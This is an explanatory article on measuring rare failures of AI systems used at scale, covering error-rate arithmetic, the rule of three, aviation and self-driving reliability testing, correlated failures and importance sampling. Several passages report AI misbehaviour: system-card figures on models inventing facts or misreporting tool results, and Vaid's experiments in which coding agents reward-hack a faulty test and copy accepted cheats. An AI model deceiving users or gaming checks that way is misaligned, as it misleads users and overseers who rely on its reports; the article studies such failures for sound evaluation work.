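# Rare failures of AI systems used at very large scale, and how they are detected

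## How a low error rate becomes a steady number of incidents

An AI system that rarely errs can still err every day if enough people use it. Companies, hospitals, governments and armed forces now give large volumes of work to AI, especially to language models, which learn from text and can answer questions, write code and operate other software. People query these models billions of times a day, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026). At that volume, a failure that no tester has ever seen may happen every day. Researchers study such failures with methods from statistics and from reliability engineering, which estimates how often aircraft, reactors and cars break down.

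A *decision* is one output of an automated system that a person or another system acts on, such as an answer, a label on an image, a command to another program (a *tool call*), or a recommended target. A decision is a *failure* if it goes wrong in some stated way. The *per-decision error rate*, p, is the probability that a single decision is a failure of that kind, so a model has one rate for wrong dates and another for invented court rulings. *Exposure*, n, is the number of decisions over which somebody counts the failures, though it may be measured in miles for vehicles and in hours for other machines. An *incident* is a failure that has an effect outside the system. Many failures don't become incidents because a reader notices the mistake or a safeguard blocks the command, and many incidents never reach a public record.

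An error rate is also specific to a particular set-up. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) point out in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that changing the model, prompt or tools can invalidate the evidence for that rate.

### Two formulas

If a system makes n decisions and each fails with probability p, the expected number of failures is n × p. If the failures are independent, all n decisions go right with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

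A system that makes ten million decisions a day with an error rate of one in a million will produce ten failures a day on average, or about 3,650 a year. Only one day in 22,000 will pass without a failure, and on about 39 days in 40 the count will be between 4 and 17. A test of the same system on 10,000 prompts has a 1% chance of producing even one failure.

The expected number of failures is easy to confuse with the chance of at least one. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues assume a million queries a day and a failure rate of one in a million, and treat both formulas as giving one. The expected number is one, but the chance of at least one failure is 63%, so more than a third of days would have no failures. The formula for that chance also requires failures to be independent, which the formula for the expected number does not. If a faulty update causes a month's worth of failures in one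 afternoon, the average is still ten a day, but the daily count is no longer steady.

The number of incidents is the number of failures multiplied by the share that get past every check. If one in ten does, the ten failures a day become one incident a day. That share depends heavily on the setting. A person who reads a draft letter before sending it catches many of the errors, but an agent with permission to delete files may act before anyone can step in.

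### What to divide by

The same failures can produce very different rates depending on the measure of exposure, such as answers or users. The system above fails about once in a million answers, so a person who receives 20 answers a day for a year has about a 1 in 137 chance of receiving at least one failure. Its failure rate could be reported as either one in a million answers or about one in 137 regular users a year.

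OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives rates per user and per message for ChatGPT. These rates measure signs of distress in what users write, not failures of the model, but the same arithmetic applies. About 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, compared with 0.01% of messages, because a single such message is enough to count the user. For suicidal thoughts, the figures are 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, though the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the two user rates come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week, based on roughly 800 million weekly users.

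A single answer can contain many factual claims, so the error rate also depends on whether errors are counted per claim or per response. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2*, this is why error rates per claim are far lower than error rates per response. The gap varies by model. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart of models from 2025 and earlier, o3 got 12.7% of its claims wrong and made a major wrong claim in 22.0% of its responses. For gpt-5-thinking, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%. Part of the reason these are so close is probably that the first figure includes every wrong claim, while the second includes only responses with a serious one. Wrong claims may also be concentrated in a few responses.

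Self-driving cars show how far a raw count can mislead. Companies that test them on public roads in California report disengagements, meaning exits from autonomous mode (these are not crashes). Pan and colleagues set the reports of four companies, from December 2017 to November 2019, against the miles each had driven:

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 |
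| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 |

Waymo has the most events but the lowest rate, while Zoox has about a quarter as many events and seven times the rate. Comparing rates per mile is also imperfect, because the companies may have driven on easier or harder roads, and a hazard that no human driver reacted to isn't recorded as a disengagement. Nobody recorded the exposure for most published accounts of AI incidents, so Pan and colleagues use those accounts only to classify causes, not to calculate a rate.

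### Tasks of many steps

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task through a series of tool calls, and one failed step can make the whole task fail. If each step fails independently with probability p, the agent gets through T steps with probability (1 − p)^T, which *Beyond pass@1* (2026) uses as its baseline. If p is one in a million, a 50-step task fails about once in 20,000 attempts. If p is 1%, it fails 39.5% of the time. For 99% of 50-step tasks to succeed, p must be about 1 in 5,000 or lower.

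Real agents do both better and worse than this baseline. One of the ten models in *Beyond pass@1*, Qwen3 30B, completed 75.8% of short tasks. On tasks about four times as long, the formula predicts 33.0%, but it completed only 22.2%. Yet the average over all ten models fell only from 76.3% to 50.5%, where the same calculation would give about 34%. Clustered errors could explain success above the prediction, because when errors fall in the same tasks, more of the other tasks are error-free. An error rate that rises during a task could explain success below it. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that accuracy per step did fall across long runs, from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last, and that agents rarely recovered from a first error. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of the field, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", and says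 runs typically either go well or go badly wrong.

A system's design can also weaken the link between task length and failure. The system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) split its task into the smallest possible steps, so that each agent had only one thing to get right in each step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites this as evidence that length alone does not explain reliability. It also recommends treating each task as a cluster when estimating uncertainty, because the steps within a task are correlated. A thousand 50-step tasks are therefore weaker evidence than 50,000 independent trials.

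### Severity

Ten failures a day could be ten wrong dates, or nine wrong dates and a deleted database. Average accuracy is the same in both cases. It also doesn't show how often rare failures occur, because a system that fails once in 100,000 decisions and one that fails once in a billion will most likely both score 100% on a test of a few thousand questions.

The usual remedy is to state risk as the probability of a failure multiplied by its average severity. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores agents this way, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for violations of low, medium and high severity. It keeps the result out of its overall reliability score, because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. Multiplying probability by severity has a milder form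 of the same problem. Because the severity scale stops at 1, a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe lowers the safety score by only a millionth. It seems better to report probability and severity side by side, or to set a separate limit for the worst class of failure, as aviation does. The paper cites a US target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

Two systems with the same error rate can differ greatly in how severe their errors are. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) put 10,000 factual questions to 21 models whose weights are public and graded each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (confident fabrication). DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B had the same error rate, 0.586, though many of the questions were traps, so this is no guide to everyday use. Wang then applied a formula from seismology that describes how quickly earthquakes become rarer as they grow stronger. By the fitted slopes,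 each further point of severity cuts the number of errors by a factor of about 13 for Ministral but only about 4.5 for DeepSeek, so a larger share of DeepSeek's serious errors lies at the extreme end. Wang could not reliably predict the number of grave errors from the mild ones. An extrapolation from errors on easy questions to grave errors on hard ones came within a factor of 1.5 of the actual number for only 4 of the 21 models, and it was too low for 17.

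Severe failures can also concentrate on a few inputs. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), the average rate of high-risk errors per question fell from 12.0% to 2.6% when the models received clean supporting evidence. But on the worst question, averaged over all the conditions in the study, all 34 models answered wrongly and 33 made a high-risk error, so a doctor who asked that question would be almost certain to get a severe failure.

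### How reliable people are

Human error rates are an obvious benchmark for AI systems, and on some tasks they are very low. *Humans are very reliable agents* (alyssavance, 2022), a LessWrong forum essay, estimates them from accident statistics. US buyers purchase around 10 billion rounds of ammunition a year, and about 500 people a year die in gun accidents, or one per 20 million rounds. A machine that made ten million decisions a day with that failure rate would kill someone every two days on average. For driving, the essay starts from one death per 100 million miles, assumes 100 decisions per mile, and arrives at one fatal decision in 10 billion. For cosmetic surgery, it starts from one death per 300,000 operations, assumes 200 chances to kill the patient in each, and arrives at one death per 60 million chances.

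The driving figure depends heavily on how many critical decisions drivers are assumed to make. A commenter, ArthurB, objected that drivers do not make 100 life-or-death decisions per mile; they make many small ones, and can correct most of the bad ones with the next. Assuming one critical decision per mile changes the figure from one in 10 billion to one in 100 million. ArthurB also wanted to compare machines with rested, attentive drivers. Another commenter replied that the average driver, with drunk drivers included, is the right comparison if machines are to replace everyone.

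The writer gwern raised the most awkward objection, asking why the shooting figure leaves out suicides and murders, and why a pilot who deliberately flies into a mountain should not count as a human failure. alyssavance answered that intentional killing resembles misalignment (a system pursuing the wrong goal) more than error. The distinction is defensible, but people die either way, and anyone comparing machines with the people they would replace has to apply it the same way to both.

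Several commenters argued that the credit does not belong to individuals. Road engineers have made crashes rarer and less deadly, surgeons have had generations to improve their methods, and institutions catch mistakes before they do harm. One recalled reading that pilots make an error about every six minutes and have time to correct it. The objection that mistakes are caught in time seems the strongest, because the essay counts *incidents* per decision, while an AI benchmark counts *failures* per decision. A handwriting test counts every misread digit, but the shooting statistics leave out careless moments that hurt no one, and there may be thousands of those for each death. The human figures are therefore a fair standard for a complete AI system with its safeguards, but too harsh for the model alone.

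### Finding a failure and measuring its rate

Whether a system can fail in a particular rare way is a separate question from how often it does so in use. To answer the first question, testers look for failures wherever they expect them. To answer the second, they need a sample that resembles real use, or a way to correct for the differences.

A new model can deceive users less often than its predecessor on one set of prompts and more often on another. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports how often GPT-5.2 Thinking deceived users, for example by inventing facts or misreporting what a tool had returned. In a large sample of real traffic, the rate was 1.6%, down from 7.7% for its predecessor. On prompts similar to those that had led to deception before, it was 5.4%. When testers asked about an image, removed the image and demanded an answer in a strict format, the rate was 88.8%,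 up from 34.3%. A traffic sample alone might never have revealed that increase.

A failure can be rare because the input that triggers it is rare, or because the model responds badly to a common input only once in thousands of attempts. Angell and colleagues observe that most safety tests vary the input and sample only one or a few outputs for each, so they tend to miss the second kind of failure.

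Hard tests are a poor guide to how often a model fails in ordinary use, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) states that its error rates on them do not represent average traffic. In simulated conversations about self-harm with adversarial users, 96.7% of the previous default model's responses were acceptable, compared with 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI saw no matching increase in bad responses when it tried the new model on real users. Such conversations may be rare in practice, or the trial may have been too small to detect the difference.

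## What a test without failures can prove

A test that finds no failures rules out only error rates so high that at least one failure would almost certainly have appeared, so the true rate may still be above zero.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system passes n trials in a row. If its error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. By convention, testers reject any rate that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the *upper bound* at 95% confidence, and it solves the equation

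(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so n ≈ 3/p, or p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

After 1,000 trials without a failure, a system's failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures a day at a million decisions a day. Lowering that upper bound to one in a million takes three million trials without a failure, and even then the system could fail once a day at the same volume.

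The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A perfect system will pass all 1,000 trials, but a system that fails on average once in 1,000 decisions will also pass them 37% of the time. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95% confidence means that if the true rate were above the bound, a test with no failures would happen at most 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% probability that the true rate is below the bound.

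Good systems often fail such a test too. A system that errs once in ten million decisions is ten times better than it needs to be, yet it has a 26% chance of at least one failure in three million trials. Testers can plan for this by allowing one or two failures, but they then need more trials. For a bound of one in a million, they need 4.7 million trials if they allow one failure and 6.3 million if they allow two.

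### Measuring a rate costs more

If each trial fails with probability p, a tester expects n × p failures in n trials, and the count typically varies by about √(n × p). The relative error, r, is therefore about 1/√(n × p), which rearranges to n ≈ 1/(p r²). However rare the failures are, the tester has to see about 1/r² of them, which is 100 for an error of 10% or 25 for an error of 20%.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) considers a language model that is right 99.999% of the time. Measuring its error rate to within 10% takes ten million trials. By the rule of three, 300,000 trials without an error would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than one in 100,000.

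Small tests can also fail to reveal differences between models. Kim and colleagues gave models many variants of the same school maths problem and took a majority vote over 16 answers to each. Their method needs fewer trials because it more often picks variants the models tend to get wrong. They estimated an error rate of 0.0254% for one model and 0.0614%, about 2.4 times as high, for another. On an ordinary test of 1,000 randomly chosen variants, the first model would have a 78% chance of a perfect score and the second 54%. Both would get perfect scores about 42% of the time.

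### Aircraft and reactors

Engineers faced this problem decades ago, when computers began to control aircraft and power plants. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for ten billion hours, on average, before it fails. A laboratory would wait about 1.14 million years for a single failure if it tested one copy, or 114 years if it tested 10,000 copies at once.

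Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also asked whether a system could be tested faster than it runs in use. If it receives one input a day in use, and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the testing time falls to 1.3 years. Testing a flight controller can't be sped up this way, because it already handles ten or more inputs every second in use. Language models are closer to the first case because testers can run many copies at once, so a test of three million short prompts is large but possible. Checking whether three million answers are correct may be harder than running the prompts, and Butler and Finelli had already pointed out how much effort such checking takes for ordinary software.

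Testers also hoped to predict a program's reliability by fixing faults as they appeared and extrapolating the improvement. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would need to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

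Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics. In this approach, an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as results come in. If the observer starts with no relevant knowledge, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running another t hours without failing. The chance of another 1,000 hours without failure is therefore 50% after the first 1,000, and a 50% chance of a billion more requires a billion hours without failure first.

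Such targets are reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, even at one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

They also showed that debugging improves reliability less and less over time, because frequent faults show up early and programmers remove them, leaving the rare ones. In tests of a command-and-control system, the average time between failures grew 3.6-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. With 10,000 copies in use, such a fault would cause an error twice a year.

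One response is to require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who need higher reliability must add separate safety mechanisms. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 lists statistical testing as highly recommended for its most demanding class of software, but with a warning that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

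### Self-driving cars

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applies the same calculation to self-driving cars. The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance the cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no more deadly than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

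The distance depends on how rare the event is and on what the tester wants to show:

| Miles needed, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To show the rate is no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
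| To show a rate 20% lower than this | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row assumes that the cars are 20% better and that the tester wants an 80% chance of proving it. If they were only 5% better, proving it for deaths would take 215 billion miles. Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles by themselves between 2009 and 2015, so road tests could provide some evidence about crashes but almost none about deaths.

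### Adding other evidence

These figures assume that the tester knows nothing about a system except its test results. A tester who already has good reasons to trust the system may need fewer trials. Zhao and colleagues use *conservative Bayesian inference* to calculate how many. The tester supplies only one or two beliefs, because few people could justify a full probability distribution over every possible error rate. The method then uses whichever distribution fits those beliefs and gives the most pessimistic result.

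An assessor might start out 90% confident that a car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. If the test has no deaths, the most pessimistic assumption consistent with that belief is a 90% chance that the car only just meets the goal, with an error rate of ε, and a 10% chance that it is only just worse than a human, with a rate of p. The odds in the car's favour start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence, a factor of 2.1. Driving n miles without a death multiplies the odds by about e^(n(p − ε)), so the test takes 69 million miles instead of 275 million.

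An assessor who is only 10% confident starts at odds of 1 to 9 and needs 476 million miles. By the same formula, an assessor who starts at even odds needs about 273 million, very close to the RAND figure.

A death during the test greatly increases the number of miles needed. Suppose the assessor with 90% confidence wants to show a rate below 4.12 deaths per billion miles. This takes about 186 million miles by the formula if there are no deaths, but Zhao and colleagues calculate 3.9 billion if there is one. The most pessimistic assumption is now that a car which meets its goal is so safe that a death would be almost inexplicable. Under that assumption, a death is strong evidence that the car doesn't meet the goal.

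The saving depends on where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simulated driving, the record of similar systems, and simple safety mechanisms, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can check by conventional means. Littlewood and Strigini had already examined several such sources and found them weak. If a development method has succeeded in all ten of its projects and nothing else is known about it, the chance that the eleventh fails is still 1 in 12. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of a program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. They thought that combining kinds of evidence helps, but not dramatically.

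Strong prior confidence seems harder to justify for a language model than for an emergency brake. Engineers can't derive a large neural network's behavior from its design, and a good record on earlier models may not carry over to a new one.

Even a strong prior doesn't solve the problem. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) answered a colleague who had called the RAND paper dated. He noted that the paper reaches the same conclusion as the two 1993 papers without mentioning either, and argued that similar calculations would hold in a Bayesian framework. His argument is roughly right for the case above. A fourfold reduction in the required miles is useful, but RAND's 100 cars would still need about three years to drive 69 million miles without a death.

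### Realistic trials and a fixed system

The rule of three bounds the error rate for the mixture of inputs in the test. The bound holds in real operation only if each kind of input is as common there as it was in the test. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) sets out this condition for its own method.

A small mismatch between a test and real use can matter a lot because failures cluster on particular inputs. On one of the maths problems that Kim and colleagues used, 86% of a model's failures came from variants in which the share of water in a ratio was 1. The model treated that 1 as a cup and converted it to teaspoons. For two other models, on other problems, a single value accounted for 82% and 81% of the failures. A test of the first problem that left out a water share of 1 would miss 86% of the failures. If that value were twice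 as common among users as in the test, the error rate in use would be almost twice as high.

The system also has to stay the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says prior confidence could bring road testing down to a feasible amount, but it accepts test results only for the version of the software under test. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much more testing an update requires. Suppose a car has completed its 69 million clean miles and the developer then releases a new version. An assessor who is 99% sure that the new version is no worse needs another 19 million clean miles, while one who is 80% sure needs another 170 million.

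The second figure exceeds the original 69 million because the assessor had a direct reason to believe that the old version met its safety goal, but knows only that the new one is probably no worse. The same figures apply if the car stays the same but moves to another city. Developers of language models often change models, prompts and tools, so they may rarely have a fixed system for long enough to collect millions of trials.

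### Failures with a common cause

Independence is the easiest assumption to overlook, because a *common-cause failure* can leave the average untouched. Take the system from the previous section, which makes ten million decisions a day with an error rate of one in a million. Now suppose that its failures all come from one trigger, such as a faulty update, which strikes on one day in 100 and causes 1,000 failures that day:

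| | Independent failures | Failures with a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 3.2 | 99.5 |
| Days without a failure | 1 in 22,000 | 99 in 100 |
| Chance of 30 days without a failure | practically zero | 74% |

A company that watched the second system for a month would probably see 300 million decisions and no failures. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of one failure in 100 million decisions, but the true rate is 100 times higher. The bound is wrong because it counts each decision as a separate trial. The trigger either occurs or doesn't on a given day, so a month provides only 30 trials. The company would need about 300 days without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the trigger occurs on no more than one day in 100.

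In most real tests, the trials are partly correlated. When trials come in groups of m, such as the steps of an agent's task, statisticians use a rough correction that treats n trials as about n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation within a group. For example, a thousand tasks of 50 steps make 50,000 trials. With a correlation of 0.1, these are equivalent to about 8,500 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.006% to 0.035%.

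Backup systems are also less reliable when their failures share a cause. Butler and Finelli considered three separately written versions of a program that vote on each output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But testing cannot confirm that the failures are independent. In another of their examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so joint failures would be extremely rare if the versions failed independently. If joint failures actually happened once in ten million hours, 100 years of testing would still most likely reveal none.

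Knight and Leveson ran the best-known experiment on whether different versions of a program fail independently. They tested 27 versions on a million inputs, and Butler and Finelli describe the results. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed together far more often than independent programs would. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one programmer's version fail is more likely to make another's fail.

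Kim and colleagues found something similar when they took the majority over a language model's repeated answers to each question. As they used more answers per question, the remaining failures became more concentrated on particular inputs. Majority voting removes occasional errors but doesn't correct the answers to questions that the model gets wrong nearly every time.

If trials may not be independent, a long run without failures can even reduce confidence in a system. Salako and Zhao consider an assessor who is 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and who wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. If the assessor also suspects that trials tend to succeed or fail together, a run without failures raises confidence at first, but a very long one eventually lowers it. The system could be excellent, but a longer perfect record also makes it more plausible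 that the test cases are too easy or that the people or programs checking the results are missing failures.

If the system is simple enough that it might have no faults, confidence reaches a ceiling instead of falling. By Salako and Zhao's formula, an assessor who starts 70% confident of perfection and 10% confident that the trials are positively correlated can never become more than 87.5% confident, however long the test runs without a failure. In some cases, a few isolated failures in a long test can justify more confidence than no failures would, because they are evidence against long runs of identical results.

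### Agents that copy one another

AI agents that work together can also cause one another's failures. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines *reward hacking*, in which an agent cheats on a task to pass an automated check. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade code written to fit the tests and told agents to stop and explain if a task was impossible. When agents worked alone, 7% of them cheated.

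Vaid then gave teams of agents a shared record of earlier submissions, which labelled code that passed the tests as accepted. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. If four agents each cheated independently 7% of the time, all four would cheat about once in 42,000 attempts. But if one accepted cheat were already on record and each of the other three agents followed it 94% of the time, all three would cheat 83% of the time.

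Most of these figures come from one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, but others behaved similarly. In one experiment, a single accepted cheat on record raised gpt-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and gpt-5.6-terra's from 17% to 58%. The experiment varied only the number of accepted cheats, so the record must have caused the increases.

When an AI reviewer judged the submissions, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. A safeguard can therefore block a failure before it does harm and still leave an example for other agents to copy.

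Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. The share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later where honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% where they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the others, though part of that gap may reflect conditions that neighbours share. The cheating didn't carry over to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

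Vaid concludes that testers should let agents see the graded work of other agents, because tests of one agent at a time miss this kind of failure. The experiments don't show how often it happens in real use. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The effect also varies between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But 84 trials without cheating are compatible with a cheating rate of up to 3.5%. That limit is higher if the trials were six attempts at each of 14 problems, as in most of Vaid's experiments.

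## Experiments that measure rare failures with fewer trials

Measuring an error rate of one in a million to within 10% takes about 100 million random trials. Several methods from statistics and physics need far fewer because they concentrate on cases where failures are likely and then correct the estimate for that choice.

Experiments with these methods differ in what is random. In some, the tester draws inputs at random, the model always gives the same output for the same input, and the tester measures what share of inputs cause a failure. In others, the tester fixes the input and measures how often it causes a failure. The answers to a fixed input vary because a language model normally picks each word at random from several likely ones.

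### Importance sampling

A customer-service model might fail only on requests containing a date in an unusual format. If one request in 100,000 contains such a date, and the model gets 10% of those requests wrong, its error rate is one in a million. A tester who suspects that these dates cause failures can add one to half of the test requests. Out of 1,000 trials, about 500 will then contain an unusual date, and about 50 will fail.

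The test produced 50 failures in 1,000 trials, a rate of 5%. This is far higher than the rate in real traffic because the test contains unusual dates 50,000 times as often. To correct for this, each failure counts as 1/50,000 of a failure. The 50 failures then add up to 0.001, and dividing by 1,000 trials gives an estimated real failure rate of one in a million.

To state the rule in general, let P(x) be the probability of case x in real use, Q(x) its probability in the test, and f(x) equal 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it doesn't. The error rate p is the sum of P(x) f(x) over all cases. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

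p = Σ P(x) f(x) = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × f(x)

The right-hand side is the average of [P(x)/Q(x)] × f(x) over cases drawn from Q. The tester therefore draws n cases from Q, weights each failure by P(x)/Q(x), adds up the weights and divides by n. This is *importance sampling*. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it would equal the true rate on average if the tester repeated the test many times. A failure that is 50,000 times more likely under Q than in real use gets a weight of 1/50,000, which cancels the difference. The method requires only that Q give some probability to every failure that can happen in real use.

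In the example, 1,000 trials measure the error rate to within about 14%. Random trials would need about 53 million to do the same.

### When the weights go wrong

Suppose the same model also fails on one in a million ordinary requests, for a reason nobody suspects, so its true error rate is two in a million. Ordinary requests make up the other half of the test, and each has a weight of about 2. But the test includes only 500 of them, which gives it a 1 in 2,000 chance of including one of these failures.

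In 1,999 tests out of 2,000, the tester will report about one in a million, half the true rate. In the remaining test, a single failure with a weight of 2 will raise the estimate to about one in 500, which is 1,000 times too high. The average over all these tests is correct, but that does little to help a tester who runs only one.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error of such an estimate into two parts. In simplified notation:

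(relative error)² = (1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Here r is the share of test trials that fail. D measures how unevenly the test raises the rates of different failures, and it is zero if every failure becomes more common by the same factor. When the unusual dates are the only cause of failure, r is 5% and D is zero, which gives the 14% above. The unsuspected cause raises D to about 25,000, which makes the typical error 22 times the rate being estimated, no better than with 1,000 random trials.

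This doesn't show up in the test results. Yang and colleagues explain that the neglected failures have the largest weights but are also the least likely to turn up, so the weights the tester does see may look reassuringly similar.

Long texts make the problem worse. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the weight of an answer is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If Q makes each token of a 200-token answer 5% less likely than P does, the answer's weight is about 28,500.

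### Random text and small models

For language models, this work started with a problem simple enough for researchers to check the answers. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, generated eight kinds of random text, such as hexadecimal strings, Python code and Spanish words, and estimated how often a model would choose a particular token next. The models always chose their top-ranked token, so all the randomness was in the inputs. The models were tiny, with one, two or four layers.

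For each model and kind of text, Wu and Hilton ran the model on 4.3 billion random inputs to establish the true probabilities of output tokens. They picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and gave each method only 65,536 runs of the model to estimate them. With that many runs, direct sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

One experiment compared two forms of importance sampling. The first sampled input tokens more often the more strongly they pushed the model towards the target output, treating each position separately. The second changed an input one token at a time in a random walk, so it could also find combinations of tokens that led to the target. The first method did better on smaller models and the second on larger ones, probably because tokens interact more in larger models.

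Wu and Hilton also tested quadratic logit decomposition, a method meant to estimate the probabilities without finding a single failure. They recorded the model's *activations* (the numbers it computes internally) on ordinary inputs, split each set into two parts, and recombined the parts as if they were independent, so that 65,536 real samples yielded about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method did worse than importance sampling but better than direct sampling.

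One of their examples shows why an alternative to importance sampling matters. In it, a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody can work backwards from. Importance sampling would report a probability of zero for a given code, because no search will find an input that produces it. But the probability is easy to calculate without a search, because the codes behave like random numbers.

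### The cross-entropy method

Importance sampling works best when the test contains only failures, in the same proportions as in real use, which means sampling from Q*(x) = P(x) f(x)/p. Every weight would then equal p, so a single trial would give the exact answer. Constructing this distribution requires already knowing p, but the *cross-entropy method* approximates it by trial and error.

Kim and colleagues applied it to the school maths problems described in the previous section. Each problem is a template with blanks for names and numbers, and the tester controls how often each value appears in each blank. The procedure has five steps:

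1. Draw a batch of problems, with every value equally likely at first.
2. Run the model on them and keep the problems it gets wrong.
3. Give each failure its weight, P(x)/Q(x), and work out what share of the weighted failures contains each value.
4. Move the sampling probabilities a tenth of the way towards those shares.
5. After ten rounds, mix some of the original distribution back in and estimate the error rate by importance sampling.

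The mixing in the last step safeguards against a search that has gone badly wrong. If 10% of the trials come from the original distribution, no weight can exceed 10, so the tester needs at most ten times as many trials as with direct sampling.

The randomness here is mainly in the inputs. The outputs are also somewhat random, because each result is a majority vote over several randomly sampled model answers.

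The method saves trials only because failures cluster on a few values. On a problem about juggling balls, most of gpt-oss-20b's failures came when 2/7 of the golf balls were blue, and in one case it calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. On another problem, most of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures came when an area was 35, and it repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

On that second problem, with votes over 16 answers, the cross-entropy method needed 156 times fewer trials than direct sampling, the largest saving in the study. The saving was about threefold with votes over eight answers, and there was almost none with votes over four. The failures that remain with larger votes are more concentrated, so they are easier to target. On a problem where the same model failed 2.6% of the time and its errors were spread out, the method saved no trials even with votes over 16 answers.

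Most savings in the study were more than twofold. Kim and colleagues calculated them from the best of many batch sizes, so a tester who has to choose a batch size in advance would probably save less. The method still distinguished three models that all scored above 99.9% on one problem. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, had an error rate of 0.0328%, between the rates of the two models whose 2.4-fold difference the previous section described.

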